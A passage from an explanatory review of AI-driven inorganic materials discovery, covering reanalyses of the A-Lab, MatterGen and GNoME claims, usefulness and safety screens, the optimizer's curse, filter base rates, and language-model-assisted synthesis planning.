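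The reanalysis has weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, refitted only some of the samples, and do not claim that their fits are definitive. For many of the phosphates, they list known compounds with peaks in the right places but did not do a full refinement. Their evidence that the A-Lab's claims were unproven is stronger than their evidence about what each sample contained.

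### Mg3NiO4 step by step

Mg3NiO4 is one of the clearest cases, because both sides agree on much of what was in the sample. The Materials Project predicts a cubic crystal with a structure like table salt's, with nickel at the corners of the cell, magnesium at the centres of the faces and oxygen between them. The compound formed only after the A-Lab's operators reground and reheated the powder, and they reported a pure product.

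Ordering produces an extra peak. Consider the planes one full cell apart, which should give a peak at 21.1 degrees. The nickel and one of the three magnesium atoms scatter in step, the other two magnesium atoms scatter exactly out of step, and the oxygens cancel one another. If f is the strength with which each atom scatters X-rays, the total is

f(Ni) + f(Mg) − 2f(Mg) = f(Ni) − f(Mg)

In this oxide, nickel has 26 electrons and magnesium has 10, a large enough difference that the peak should be easy to see. If the metals share all their sites at random, every site scatters like the same average atom, so the contributions cancel and the peak disappears.

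The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1 degrees. The structure file that the A-Lab's developers supplied also has magnesium and nickel mixed on one site, so they had fitted the disordered crystal rather than the predicted one.

The cell size gives the composition. In a solid solution, the cell width usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule of thumb called Vegard's law. The A-Lab's cell was 0.42031 nanometres wide, between MgO at 0.42140 and NiO at 0.41718. The share of nickel is therefore

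(0.42140 − 0.42031) / (0.42140 − 0.41718) = 0.26

or 26 percent, almost exactly the 25 percent in Mg3NiO4. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the sample was an ordinary solid solution of MgO and NiO, which chemists have studied for decades. A table in the A-Lab's corrected supplement supports them by citing a 1992 study of the same series, with this composition in its range.

Ordered Mg3NiO4 might still form at a lower temperature or by a different route, because the furnace heat that helps atoms move also favours mixing.

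### The reply and the 2026 correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group behind the A-Lab, responded in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he readily accepted that a person could fit the diffraction data better than the lab's software had, but said his aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Readers had good reason to take the claim more broadly, since the title of their 2023 paper was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected title says "inorganic materials" instead.

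The correction also reports a manual refit of the A-Lab's patterns, which reviewers checked after publication. For each compound, Szymanski and colleagues looked for known phases that could explain the same peaks and compared the fits. This gave the corrected count of 36 successes and four inconclusive cases. They also dropped Zn2Cr3FeO8, which had been in the training data by mistake.

Both sides thus arrive at 36, but for different sets of compounds. The original campaign reported 43 compounds, including seven that made up less than half of their samples and two that formed only after work by hand. Leeman and colleagues left out the seven, which gives 36. The correction keeps those seven but leaves out seven others: the two made by hand, the four inconclusive cases, and Zn2Cr3FeO8. Mg3NiO4, for example, is in Leeman and colleagues' set but not in the correction's.

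The corrected supplement lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 compounds that remain after dropping Zn2Cr3FeO8. The other four, CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4, would therefore be the strongest candidates for new compounds. But Leeman and colleagues found that the predicted pattern of CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of the known compound Ni2(PO3)4, and they called the original fits for the other three too poor to serve as evidence. Their criticism predates the new fits, which may be better.

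### Does a disordered product count as a success?

The correction settled what "novel" meant, but not whether a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. Szymanski and colleagues still count it as one if it keeps the target's overall composition and crystal structure.

Leeman and colleagues reject this. They regard ordered and disordered versions of the same oxide as different materials because the two can differ in magnetism, electrical conduction and catalytic activity. They consider it worse to announce an ordered compound as new when the experiment produced only a known disordered one.

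The two groups can disagree about the same pattern because their definitions differ. The A-Lab's developers say the fit is satisfactory only when it includes the target, but their definition of the target can include its disordered version. Leeman and colleagues say a known disordered compound explains the pattern. Both statements could be true for five of the A-Lab's oxides of lead and antimony, all relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

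The right standard depends on the claim. A disordered product is a fair success if the claim is that software can choose precursors and a temperature that combine four elements into one crystal, but a failure if the claim is that a database predicted a real new compound, because the proposal differed from known materials in its predicted arrangement of atoms. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting, but that a knowledgeable person has to determine what was made until AI systems can handle mixed sites.

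### MatterGen's TaCr2O6

Zeni and colleagues used their model, MatterGen, to propose crystals with a target bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr2O6, by heating chromium metal with tantalum oxide, and measured a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent below the target.

The predicted crystal is a variant of rutile, the common form of titanium dioxide, with tantalum and chromium in a regular sequence that makes the unit cell three times as long. Zeni and colleagues described their product as Ta1/3Cr2/3O2 because the two metals shared sites in it, and they acknowledged this disorder.

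Juelsholt compared it with Ta1/2Cr1/2O2, a rutile oxide whose structure chemists solved in 1972. The widths of the two unit cells differ by 0.03 percent and their heights by 0.6 percent. Rotating one cell by 90 degrees makes the positions of the oxygen atoms match within the measurement error.

He then refitted the diffraction data, which Zeni and colleagues had published in full. In their fit, the atomic displacement parameters, which describe how far atoms vibrate around their average positions, were all zero. This is physically impossible, because atoms vibrate even at absolute zero.

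The error matters because vibration weakens the peaks at high angles. For vibrations of typical size, a peak at 90 degrees can lose roughly a third of its height. A model with motionless atoms makes these peaks too strong, and the program can compensate by putting fewer electrons on the metal site. It does this by replacing tantalum, which has 73 electrons, with chromium, which has 24.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
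|---|---|---|
| Composition of the main compound | Ta0.33Cr0.67O2 | Ta0.43Cr0.57O2 |
| Vibration of the atoms | Zero | Adjusted in the fit |
| Cr2O3 impurity (% by weight) | 2 | 10 |
| χ² | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The tantalum share in the new composition is uncertain by about 0.02, so the composition is closer to the known 1:1 oxide than to the predicted one. When Juelsholt fixed the vibrations at about a tenth of their size in his best fit, the fit became much worse, but the tantalum share fell only to 0.41. This suggests that the result does not depend on the exact size of the vibrations.

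However, Juelsholt's fit needed a correction for how the instrument's slit affects peak heights, and the original paper does not describe the instrument. Some of the improvement in χ² may come from this correction. He acknowledges that his composition could also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again on a well-described instrument.

The overall ratio of chromium to tantalum can't settle the question either. Juelsholt's mixture works out to about 1.8 chromium atoms per tantalum atom, and the original mixture to about 2.1. If the starting powders had the 2:1 ratio of the predicted formula, both mixtures are plausible.

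The sample would not be a new kind of material even if it had the original composition. Tantalum and chromium form rutile oxides at tantalum shares from 0 (pure CrO2) to about 0.65, so both 0.33 and 0.43 lie within a known solid solution.

### What MatterGen had already seen

Juelsholt's analysis supports a narrower claim than his title, which says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". The training set contained three rutile-type crystals with the formula TaCrO4, two from the Materials Project and one from Alexandria. All three are ordered approximations of the real oxide, which is disordered. The disordered oxide itself was in the reference set for the novelty check.

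MatterGen learned from closely related compounds and proposed TaCr2O6, another member of the same family. It did not copy the compound from its training data, because nobody had reported that exact composition. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so his paper does not include their view of these points.

The reference databases can also be wrong. The Materials Project listed another member of the family, Ta2CrO6, as an experimentally verified rutile compound. According to Juelsholt, its real structure is distorted, and the ICSD lists it correctly.

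### Bulk modulus and hardness

Juelsholt calls both tantalum chromium oxides superhard because of their bulk moduli. Bulk modulus measures how strongly a solid resists being squeezed equally from all sides, whereas hardness measures how well it resists scratching or denting. The two are related, but osmium, for example, resists compression almost as well as diamond and is far softer. The measurements therefore do not show that either oxide is superhard.

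They also do not show that MatterGen failed by missing the known oxide, whose bulk modulus is slightly higher, because the target was 200 gigapascals, not the highest possible value. The measured value is reasonably close to that target, but it is weak evidence about the ordered crystal that the model proposed, because the sample was disordered, its composition is disputed, and it also contained some Cr2O3.

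### Evidence needed for a new compound

The two reanalyses suggest what a convincing report of a new compound should include.

1. **A statement of what is new.** The discoverers should name the closest known compounds and say how theirs differs.
2. **A fit using only known compounds.** This should include the precursors, likely contaminants, known solid solutions and disordered versions of the target. The fit that includes the new compound has to be clearly better.
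3. **A plot of the fit with every significant peak explained.** Good summary statistics are not a substitute. The structure file should match the crystal that the discoverers say they made.
4. **Physically reasonable parameters.** Vibrations should not be zero or negative, and a structure with less symmetry should improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.
5. **Direct evidence of any claimed ordering.** The discoverers should calculate which peaks would appear or change height, and measure those angles carefully. If the elements have similar numbers of electrons, neutron diffraction may help, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei. In mixed nickel-zinc and nickel-cobalt phosphates, it revealed that nickel slightly prefers the smaller of two metal sites.
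6. **An independent measurement of composition.** One common method identifies elements from the X-rays they emit under an electron beam. Most such measurements average over a large volume, so they can mislead if the sample is a mixture. By the usual standards of solid-state chemistry, the A-Lab's threshold of 50 percent purity is far too low.
7. **Single-crystal diffraction where possible.** Measuring one small crystal keeps the three-dimensional information that a powder pattern loses, though growing a suitable crystal may take a separate series of experiments.
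8. **The raw data and instrument settings.** Juelsholt could identify the zero vibrations because Zeni and colleagues had published their data and refinement file, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from images.

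## Checking whether the compound is useful and safe to handle

A compound that chemists have made and correctly identified may still be useless. It may be radioactive, poisonous, quickly ruined by damp air or made with a metal that few countries mine. Neither its energy above the hull nor an S.U.N. rate reflects these problems.

### The audit of GNoME

Google DeepMind's announcement of GNoME, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), described 380,000 stable materials "that could power future technologies". The solid-state chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) then examined a sample. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they argue that an important prediction should be credible, novel and useful. By their definitions, a credible compound is one that chemists could make, and a novel one is more than a trivial extension of known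 compounds. A useful one shows some evidence of a function, which they require before calling a compound a material.

They checked the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a selection of the crystals on the Materials Project website, for obvious problems. They then picked ten crystals at random from the full list of 384,870 and searched the ICSD for the most closely related compounds.

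Several of the 250 closely resembled known compounds. K3Nd(AsO4)2, for example, is nearly identical to K3Nd(PO4)2, a laser material that chemists described in 1976. Others looked chemically impossible. TbSmF30 has 30 fluorine atoms and two metal atoms, which would normally bind only six fluorines in total, and some of the extra fluorine sits in the crystal as loose molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such formulas arise because the energy of a gas is hard to calculate.

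All ten random crystals had a known structure. In Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11, hafnium and zirconium almost certainly share sites, and niobium probably shares them too. Counting the three as one metal gives 16 atoms of that metal to 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, the same ratio as in the known compound Zr4Ir2N. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed by Ga2Nb20Os8, a new composition in a well-known family of alloys. They found the overall compositions credible. They saw no strikingly novel compound, but they expect the list to contain some.

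Neither sample gives a precise failure rate. The 250 were not chosen at random, and the other sample had only ten crystals. Even if only 74 percent of GNoME's crystals had known structures, all ten in a random sample would have them about one time in 20. The symmetry count is stronger evidence because it covers the whole list. Just over a third of GNoME's crystals belong to four symmetry types that lack an inversion centre, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common symmetry types lacks an inversion centre, and that type accounts for about 1 percent of structures.

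Artificial ordering of similar elements explains much of this excess, and simple validity checks do not catch it. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws* (2026) reports that two common limits on the distance between atoms caught only 1.6 and 3.2 percent of real crystals that researchers had deliberately damaged by distorting them or swapping ions.

Google DeepMind stood by all its claims in a statement to 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* It said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had intended GNoME to put different elements into known structures. These syntheses support the claim that many predictions are credible, but they are weaker evidence that the materials are new and little evidence that they are useful. Leslie Schoop, one of the chemists who reanalysed the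 A-Lab's data, told 404 Media that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already discovered. She thought predicting properties might be more useful than adding compounds.

The GNoME paper suggested one use for its materials, as solids that conduct lithium ions in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the proposed conductors contain "soft" negative ions, such as telluride and iodide. These bind lithium loosely, which lets it move, but they react too easily at the voltages in a battery. Oxide and fluoride ions withstand the voltage but bind lithium more tightly. A search that scores only conductivity will therefore tend to favour crystals that fail as battery materials.

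### Radioactive and toxic elements

Cheetham and Seshadri found that 18,138 entries in GNoME's full list of stable crystals contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, and 23,529 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 10.8 percent of the list. Actinium alone appears in about 6,754 entries. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope, which has a half-life of about 22 years.

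Removing these entries takes very little computing, but which elements to exclude depends on the purpose. Di Gianluca and colleagues also excluded uranium, thorium and the poisonous metal thallium from one of their three lists of targets, whereas someone looking for a nuclear fuel would keep the uranium.

Filtering compounds by the elements they contain is a crude test for toxicity, because the danger depends on the compound. Barium carbonate is a rat poison, but patients can swallow barium sulfate before X-rays because it barely dissolves in the body. Toxicity also matters at every stage, from the starting powder to disposal.

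### Reactions with air and water

The hull normally includes only compounds of the candidate's own elements, so a material on the hull can still react with air. Pure iron is on the hull because nothing made only of iron has a lower energy at ordinary pressure, but it still rusts. Turning iron and oxygen into Fe2O3 releases about 1.7 eV per atom, roughly 17 times the usual allowance of 0.1 eV per atom for metastable crystals.

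A calculated test for stability in air has to include oxygen, water and carbon dioxide as possible reactants. Including them removed about two-thirds of the A-Lab's 432 candidates. The test can be too strict, because it would reject aluminium, which survives in air under a thin layer of its own oxide. It is hard to calculate whether such a layer will form and protect the solid beneath, and exposing a sample to air is usually quicker.

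A compound can also create a new hazard when it reacts with air. Many sulfides that conduct lithium ions well release hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, on contact with moisture. A factory can handle them in dry rooms and sealed cells, but the screening score doesn't include the cost of doing so.

### Scarce or concentrated supply

A few countries or companies control the supply of some elements. Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

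H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If three countries produce 60, 30 and 10 percent of a metal, H is 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600. Ten equal producers would give 1,000, and a single producer would give 10,000. Betala and colleagues calculate one index for production and another for known reserves, and their figures appear to be in thousands.

| Source of the crystals | Production index | Reserve index |
|---|---|---|
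| Experimentally reported crystals | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| DiffCSP | 3.29 | 2.60 |
| MatterGen | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Alexandria | 4.02 | 3.33 |
| OQMD | 4.22 | 3.29 |
| PLaID++ | 5.23 | 3.36 |

All 12 generative models score worse on both indices than the experimentally reported crystals. PLaID++, which produced the most stable crystals, has the worst production score. One plausible reason is that chemists mostly work with elements they can buy, while neither generative models nor stability rewards account for price.

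The index measures only concentration, not price or the total amount available, so an abundant element can score badly if one country does most of the mining. Averaging over a compound's elements can also hide a small but essential amount of a scarce one.

A candidate's supply risk is also hard to infer from its other scores. *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials* (2026) ranked 54 possible solar-cell compounds by band gap, resemblance to known crystals, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and another measure of supply risk. No two scores had a correlation stronger than 0.27, so even the two supply measures were apparently only weakly correlated. Combining nearly independent scores removes candidates quickly. If 30 percent of candidates pass each of four independent tests, only 0.8 percent pass all four.

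### Defects, doping and grain size

Many useful properties come from imperfections that a perfect-crystal calculation omits. Adding one phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms raises silicon's conductivity at room temperature roughly a millionfold. A repeating cell with that phosphorus concentration would need about a million atoms, whereas MatterGen was trained on cells of up to 20 atoms. Researchers can study a dopant such as phosphorus in a smaller cell, but they first have to choose which dopant to add.

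Defects can also produce a property that the perfect crystal lacks. Perfect Fe2VAl is calculated to be nonmagnetic, but a high concentration of defects can make the material magnetic.

The size of the grains matters too. A metal's strength often follows the Hall–Petch relation,

strength = σ₀ + k / √d

where d is the grain diameter, and σ₀ and k are constants for the metal. Shrinking the grains from 100 micrometres to 1 multiplies the second term by ten. Both samples have the same unit cell, so a model that receives only the cell must predict the same strength for both.

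Zeni and colleagues steered MatterGen towards materials with chosen mechanical, electronic and magnetic properties, and calculations are more reliable for some of these properties than for others. Bulk modulus depends mainly on the average stiffness of the bonds, so a few defects hardly change it. Magnetic density is also largely a property of the perfect crystal. But a good permanent magnet must also resist demagnetization, which depends heavily on its grains and the boundaries between them.

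### Why the most extreme predictions disappoint

Researchers usually rank candidates by a predicted property and try to make those at the top. Every prediction has an error, and the candidates at the top tend to be those with favourable errors. Their real values are therefore worse than predicted on average, even if the predictions are right on average across the whole list. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). In their example, three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a typical error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

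If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, a simple formula corrects for the effect:

expected true value = m + [t² / (t² + e²)] × (prediction − m)

Here m is the average for all candidates, t is the spread of their true values and e is the typical prediction error. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the candidates' bulk moduli average 100 gigapascals with a true spread of 40, and that the prediction error is 20. The fraction is 1,600 / (1,600 + 400) = 0.8, so a crystal with a predicted value of 200 has an expected true value of

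100 + 0.8 × (200 − 100) = 180 gigapascals

The true value would still have a standard deviation of about 18 gigapascals around 180, so the crystal would have roughly a 13 percent chance of reaching 200. If the prediction error were 40 gigapascals, the expected value would be only 150.

The shortfall grows with the length of the list. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of how to choose among changes to an AI system, gives a formula for the best of many candidates. With the invented numbers above, the best of 10 crystals would have a predicted value of about 169 gigapascals and a true value of about 155. For the best of 1,000, the values would be about 245 and 216. The longer search still finds a stiffer crystal, but the shortfall roughly doubles, from 14 to 29 gigapascals.

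A fixed threshold has a similar effect. Suppose a crystal's true value is 20 gigapascals below the threshold and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 20 gigapascals. The crystal passes about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its predicted value is about 31 gigapascals too high on average. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) describes a search that kept 773 candidates with a calculated superconducting temperature above 5 kelvin and an energy less than 200 meV per atom above the hull. Some probably passed because of favourable errors in one or both calculations.

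The correction does not suit every model. A model trained to minimize its squared error already pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, so adding the correction would make them too pessimistic. That protection is weaker for crystals unlike the training data, which searches for extreme properties tend to select. Szymanski and Bartel suggest in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* that researchers run more calculations on materials with extreme properties and add the results to the training data. Recalculating a candidate with a different method also helps, because the two methods' errors are partly independent.

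MatterGen's TaCr2O6 was less stiff than its target, as expected from this effect, though the sample's disputed composition could also explain the difference.

### SCIGEN's two compounds

SCIGEN steers a diffusion model toward crystals whose magnetic atoms form a chosen flat pattern, such as the kagome lattice of triangles joined at their corners. In a triangle, three magnetic moments cannot all point opposite to one another, and this conflict can produce unusual magnetic states. At each denoising step, SCIGEN overwrites part of the crystal with a copy of the pattern at the same noise level, and the diffusion model fills in the rest.

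The search generated 10.06 million crystals, of which 1.01 million passed a quick stability screen. The team ran DFT on 26,000 of these, and a neural network classified 41 percent of the crystals whose calculations succeeded as magnetic. The team chose two proposed compounds to make, TiPdBi and TiPdSb. Neither contains any of the ten magnetic elements that SCIGEN placed on the patterns in the main search, so both compounds seem to have come from a separate run.

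The furnace produced TiPd0.22Bi0.88, with about a fifth of the predicted palladium, and Ti0.5Pd1.5Sb, with three palladium atoms per titanium atom instead of one. Their crystal symmetries also differed from the predictions. Both compounds show common kinds of magnetic behaviour. The first is paramagnetic, meaning that a magnetic field weakly attracts it, and the second is diamagnetic, meaning that a field weakly repels it.

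MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* (2025) announced that the model's predictions "largely aligned" with the measured properties. The developers' paper, *Structural constraint integration in a generative model*, is more careful. It states that the experiments are not "direct validations" of the proposed crystals and attributes the differences to disorder and competing phases. The paper's wording is the better guide, since a measurement on Ti0.5Pd1.5Sb cannot confirm a prediction about TiPdSb. The project led chemists to two compounds but did not test whether SCIGEN can predict a useful property.

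### Predicted superconductors

Superconductors allow a clearer comparison, because a sample either loses all electrical resistance below some temperature or does not. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) describes ElementsClaw, a system that combines a language model with models of atomic structure. The team made nearly pure samples of three compounds it proposed, HfZr3Re8, HfZrRe4 and Hf3ZrRe8, and all three were superconductors. They also tried to make HfZrRe, which ElementsClaw had rejected for being more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, but it separated into several phases.

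Including a rejected candidate is good practice, but one control is too few to measure how reliable the rejections are. The three successes are also not fully independent. Each has two rhenium atoms for every atom of hafnium or zirconium, and these last two metals readily share sites in a crystal, so the three may be compositions of one solid solution.

Lesser, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Electron-affinity difference distributions as an organizing principle for superconductivity*, training models on the arrangement of neighbouring atoms. The most informative feature was how much neighbours differ in electron affinity, the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. This led them to PtPb3Bi, a crystal already in the ICSD, and measurements confirmed that it superconducts. They avoided most of the earlier checks because somebody had already made the crystal.

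Verbitsky, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Superconductors in the PtPb3Bi Structure Type*, then replaced the platinum with ten other metals, following an old rule of thumb that superconductivity tends to recur among crystals with the same structure. The gold, palladium and rhodium compounds had the same structure and superconducted below 4.9, 4.2 and 3.4 kelvin, respectively. Nickel gave a related structure, and the other six metals gave neither structure under the conditions tried.

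The compositions also differed from the ideal formula. The rhodium compound was RhPb1.56Bi2.68, with more bismuth than lead. Lead and bismuth scatter X-rays almost equally, so Verbitsky and colleagues dissolved crystals in acid to measure the ratio of the two. Composition varied slightly between crystals from the same batch, but at least five crystals of each compound became superconducting at similar temperatures.

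These compounds are useful for studying how disorder affects superconductivity, but they are unlikely to replace existing magnet wire. The gold compound, the best of the three, stops superconducting in a magnetic field of about 3 tesla even near absolute zero. Niobium–titanium, the usual wire in hospital MRI scanners, superconducts up to about 9 kelvin and in much stronger fields, and it contains neither gold nor lead.

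## Dividing the work between models, robots and scientists

Models propose crystals far faster than laboratories can test them. The A-Lab's first campaign tried 57 targets in 17 days. At that pace, trying 10,000 proposals would take more than eight years. Researchers therefore use calculations to filter the proposals first, and how much this helps depends on how many of the proposals can be made.

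### How rare successes limit a filter

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model proposes 10,000 crystals and chemists could make 1 percent of them. A filter keeps 80 percent of those 100 and wrongly passes 5 percent of the other 9,900. The shortlist then has 80 real compounds and 495 false ones, so only about 14 percent of its 575 entries are real. In general,

real share of the shortlist = p × k / [p × k + (1 − p) × f]

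where p is the share of proposals that chemists could make (the base rate), k is the share of those that the filter keeps, and f is the share of the rest that it wrongly passes. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Real compounds on the shortlist | Length of the shortlist | Real share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 575 | 14 |
| The filter keeps every real compound | 100 | 595 | 17 |
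| It wrongly passes 2.5% instead of 5% | 80 | 328 | 24 |
| It wrongly passes 1% | 80 | 179 | 45 |
| Chemists could make 0.1% of the proposals | 8 | 508 | 1.6 |
| Chemists could make 10% of the proposals | 800 | 1,250 | 64 |

Suppose that a laboratory has time for 100 attempts and always succeeds when a compound can be made. It gets 14 compounds from the original shortlist. Halving the false passes raises this to 24, and doubling the number of attempts raises it to 28. If only one proposal in 1,000 can be made, the two improvements raise the yield by almost the same amount, so the better choice is the cheaper one, which is usually computing. If one in ten can be made, halving the false passes adds only about a fifth, while doubling the attempts still doubles the yield. Better computation therefore helps less as the proposals improve, and adding furnaces becomes the better choice. Keeping more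 of the real compounds on the shortlist hardly matters unless the laboratory can work through all of it.

A false-pass rate of 5 percent is optimistic. Prein and colleagues tested their synthesizability score on Materials Project compounds, about 28 percent of which chemists had made. The score passed 82 percent of the compounds that had been made, and 76 percent of all the compounds it passed had been made. Those figures imply a false-pass rate of about 10 percent. The simpler rule of accepting anything within 50 meV per atom of the hull had a rate of about 27 percent. If 1 percent of candidates were real, about 8 percent of the score's shortlist would be real, and about 3 percent of the simpler rule's. The actual false-pass rates are probably somewhat lower, because some of the compounds counted as false passes have never been tried.

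There is no good measurement of the success rate for raw model output. The 24 percent success rate that Di Gianluca and colleagues found is for crystals that DFT had already screened and placed on or near a convex hull.

A second filter with the same error rates as the first would cut the 575 candidates to about 89, of which 64 would be real, if the two filters made independent mistakes. But two filters that both learned from PBE energies will make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

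### Compounds that other laboratories made independently

The best evidence for trusting the calculations comes from GNoME, whose search started from March 2021 snapshots of the Materials Project and other databases. Merchant and colleagues later compared its results with the ICSD and found 736 experimental structures that matched ones GNoME had obtained independently. Google DeepMind (2023) says outside researchers created these crystals "in concurrent work".

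The 736 materials appear both among GNoME's predictions and among the compounds chemists have made. The chemists did not set out to test GNoME and had no stake in its predictions, so the matches are good evidence that it can find real compounds. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google DeepMind said that external researchers had "verified" the materials, which could suggest a deliberate test.

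The figure is about 0.2 percent of the 381,000 new crystals on GNoME's final hull, but that is not a success rate either, because nobody had tried to make most of the others and failed attempts would not appear in the ICSD. It is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The matches probably come disproportionately from the easier predictions, because chemists often extend known families of compounds and GNoME found most of its crystals by substituting elements in known ones.

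A second comparison roughly shows how much GNoME covers. The Materials Project added 3,182 compositions after the snapshot, and GNoME's database had 2,202 of them, or 69 percent. The structures matched for 91 percent of those. However, the Materials Project also adds crystals that nobody has made, so the comparison partly measures agreement between two sets of calculations.

Filters are also improving. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on Alexandria, which now holds about 15 million DFT calculations. One network predicts a crystal's distance from the hull with an average error of 8.6 meV per atom compared with DFT. The paper also reports that, among known compounds made by solid-state synthesis, 59 percent were on Alexandria's hull and 92 percent were within 50 meV per atom of it. A filter that accepted only materials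 on the hull would therefore reject about two in five of these real compounds, while a threshold of 50 meV per atom would reject fewer than one in ten.

One of CrysVCD's developers told MIT News that validation, especially the stability tests, takes "something like 90 percent" of the computing needed to create usable materials. Generators that produce fewer unstable crystals therefore save money even if the final shortlist is no better.

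### Which errors more computing could remove

In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step of an AI-written proof. Pires and colleagues point out that materials science has no equivalent. Checking a stability claim requires at least a DFT calculation, which is approximate, and checking a synthesis claim requires a laboratory and often weeks of work.

Some mistakes can be avoided just by running a check that somebody left out, such as the ICSD search that Widdowson and Kurlin ran on the A-Lab's products in seconds. Avoiding others requires a better input, such as a new pseudopotential for ytterbium.

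A third group needs calculations that researchers know how to do but that aren't yet practical for every set of elements. Di Gianluca and colleagues say a full prediction would cover the liquid, the solid solutions and any ordering of the atoms at each temperature. Specialists already do this for well-studied systems by combining measured and calculated data. Rougher calculations can still help. A language model with access to Alexandria rejected one candidate solar-cell material, SrSnS2, because forming it from SrS and SnS releases only 6 meV per atom. Mixing entropy contributes more than that at furnace temperatures, so strontium and tin would probably share sites.

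DFT's own error is harder to remove. The same language model, which Pires and colleagues asked to look for missing compounds of barium, zirconium and sulfur, found Ba4ZrS6. It is 21 meV per atom below its competitors, and nobody appears to have reported it. But adding it to the hull pushes a known compound, Ba2ZrS4, 7 meV per atom above the hull. The reaction that decides between them is

Ba2ZrS4 + 2 BaS → Ba4ZrS6

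The reaction between the two solids releases only 18 meV per atom according to DFT, while computed formation energies of sulfides typically differ from measured ones by 83 meV per atom. Part of that error should cancel, but nobody can tell in advance how much. Repeating the calculation with the same functional would give the same answer, so the model proposed heating the solids together to see whether they react. A different functional would add evidence, but it has its own errors.

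No calculation can prove that a list of competing phases is complete, because another crystal is always possible. No present method can model a powder through hours in a furnace, with its grain boundaries, evaporating precursors and crucible walls. Calculated energies do predict some reaction steps. For example, calculations show that barium titanate reacts with barium oxide to form Ba2TiO4, the intermediate that diffraction experiments find when chemists start from barium carbonate. Energies are much less reliable for choosing recipes. When Pires and colleagues ranked recipes by the energy released, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the precursors that chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions involve materials that nobody handles in air.

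### Could computation replace synthesis?

The argument for replacing laboratory confirmation with computation is that all these processes obey known physics, so faster computers and better approximations should eventually capture them. They nearly do for well-understood families of materials. Gautier and colleagues succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, and after a record like that, a chemist could reasonably believe the next prediction before making the material.

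More accurate energy calculations would have ruled out three of the A-Lab's 17 failed targets, but Szymanski and colleagues attribute 13 others to experimental barriers such as slow reactions. Calculating reaction rates could in principle have predicted those failures, but the calculations would have to cover far longer times than today's simulations do.

Computation can therefore prevent many failed experiments by ruling out candidates before anyone tries to make them. It is less able to replace the experiment that confirms a compound. Even if a prediction were perfect, someone would still have to make the material before it could be used in a battery.

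### People choosing from a computed list

In the simplest arrangement, software narrows the list and people choose what to make. Prein and colleagues went from 4.4 million candidate crystals to 24 synthesis attempts this way, and the experiments took three days. Software analysed the X-ray patterns, and an expert then checked whether each target was present.

Computing costs little compared with laboratory work, and most of the cost of a confirmed prediction comes from failed attempts to make compounds. Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute put the electricity for one screening at about $2.50 per compound identified, excluding the cost of the computers. His team tried to make six of the predicted compounds, each from a different set of elements. Only one set yielded new compounds, and Di Gianluca and colleagues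 note that these were not the predicted ones.

Di Gianluca and colleagues did the laboratory work themselves and gave some of the analysis to Claude, Anthropic's language model. They melted each sample three to five times, for 15 to 30 seconds each time, then heated some for a week. Claude searched the literature and fitted X-ray patterns under their instructions. The researchers checked its output against the measured data and made the final choice of structures.

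Pires and colleagues let a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, choose the material, giving it access to a set of property models, a table of 17.4 billion computed reactions and Alexandria. Asked for a solar-cell material that survives air, it proposed Sr2ZrCu2S5. It could only place the band gap between 1.0 and 1.6 eV, so it recommended a more accurate calculation before any experiment. The researchers ran one and got 0.98 eV, too small for the purpose. The model's backup, a form of SrZrCu2S4, came out at 1.63 eV. The conversation took 26 minutes.

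The same model with web search alone suggested a compound that the literature already discusses. That comparison used only one run of each kind, and nobody has reported making any of the proposed materials. The arrangement quickly produces better-argued candidates, but a chemist still has to test them.

### Robots that plan and run the syntheses

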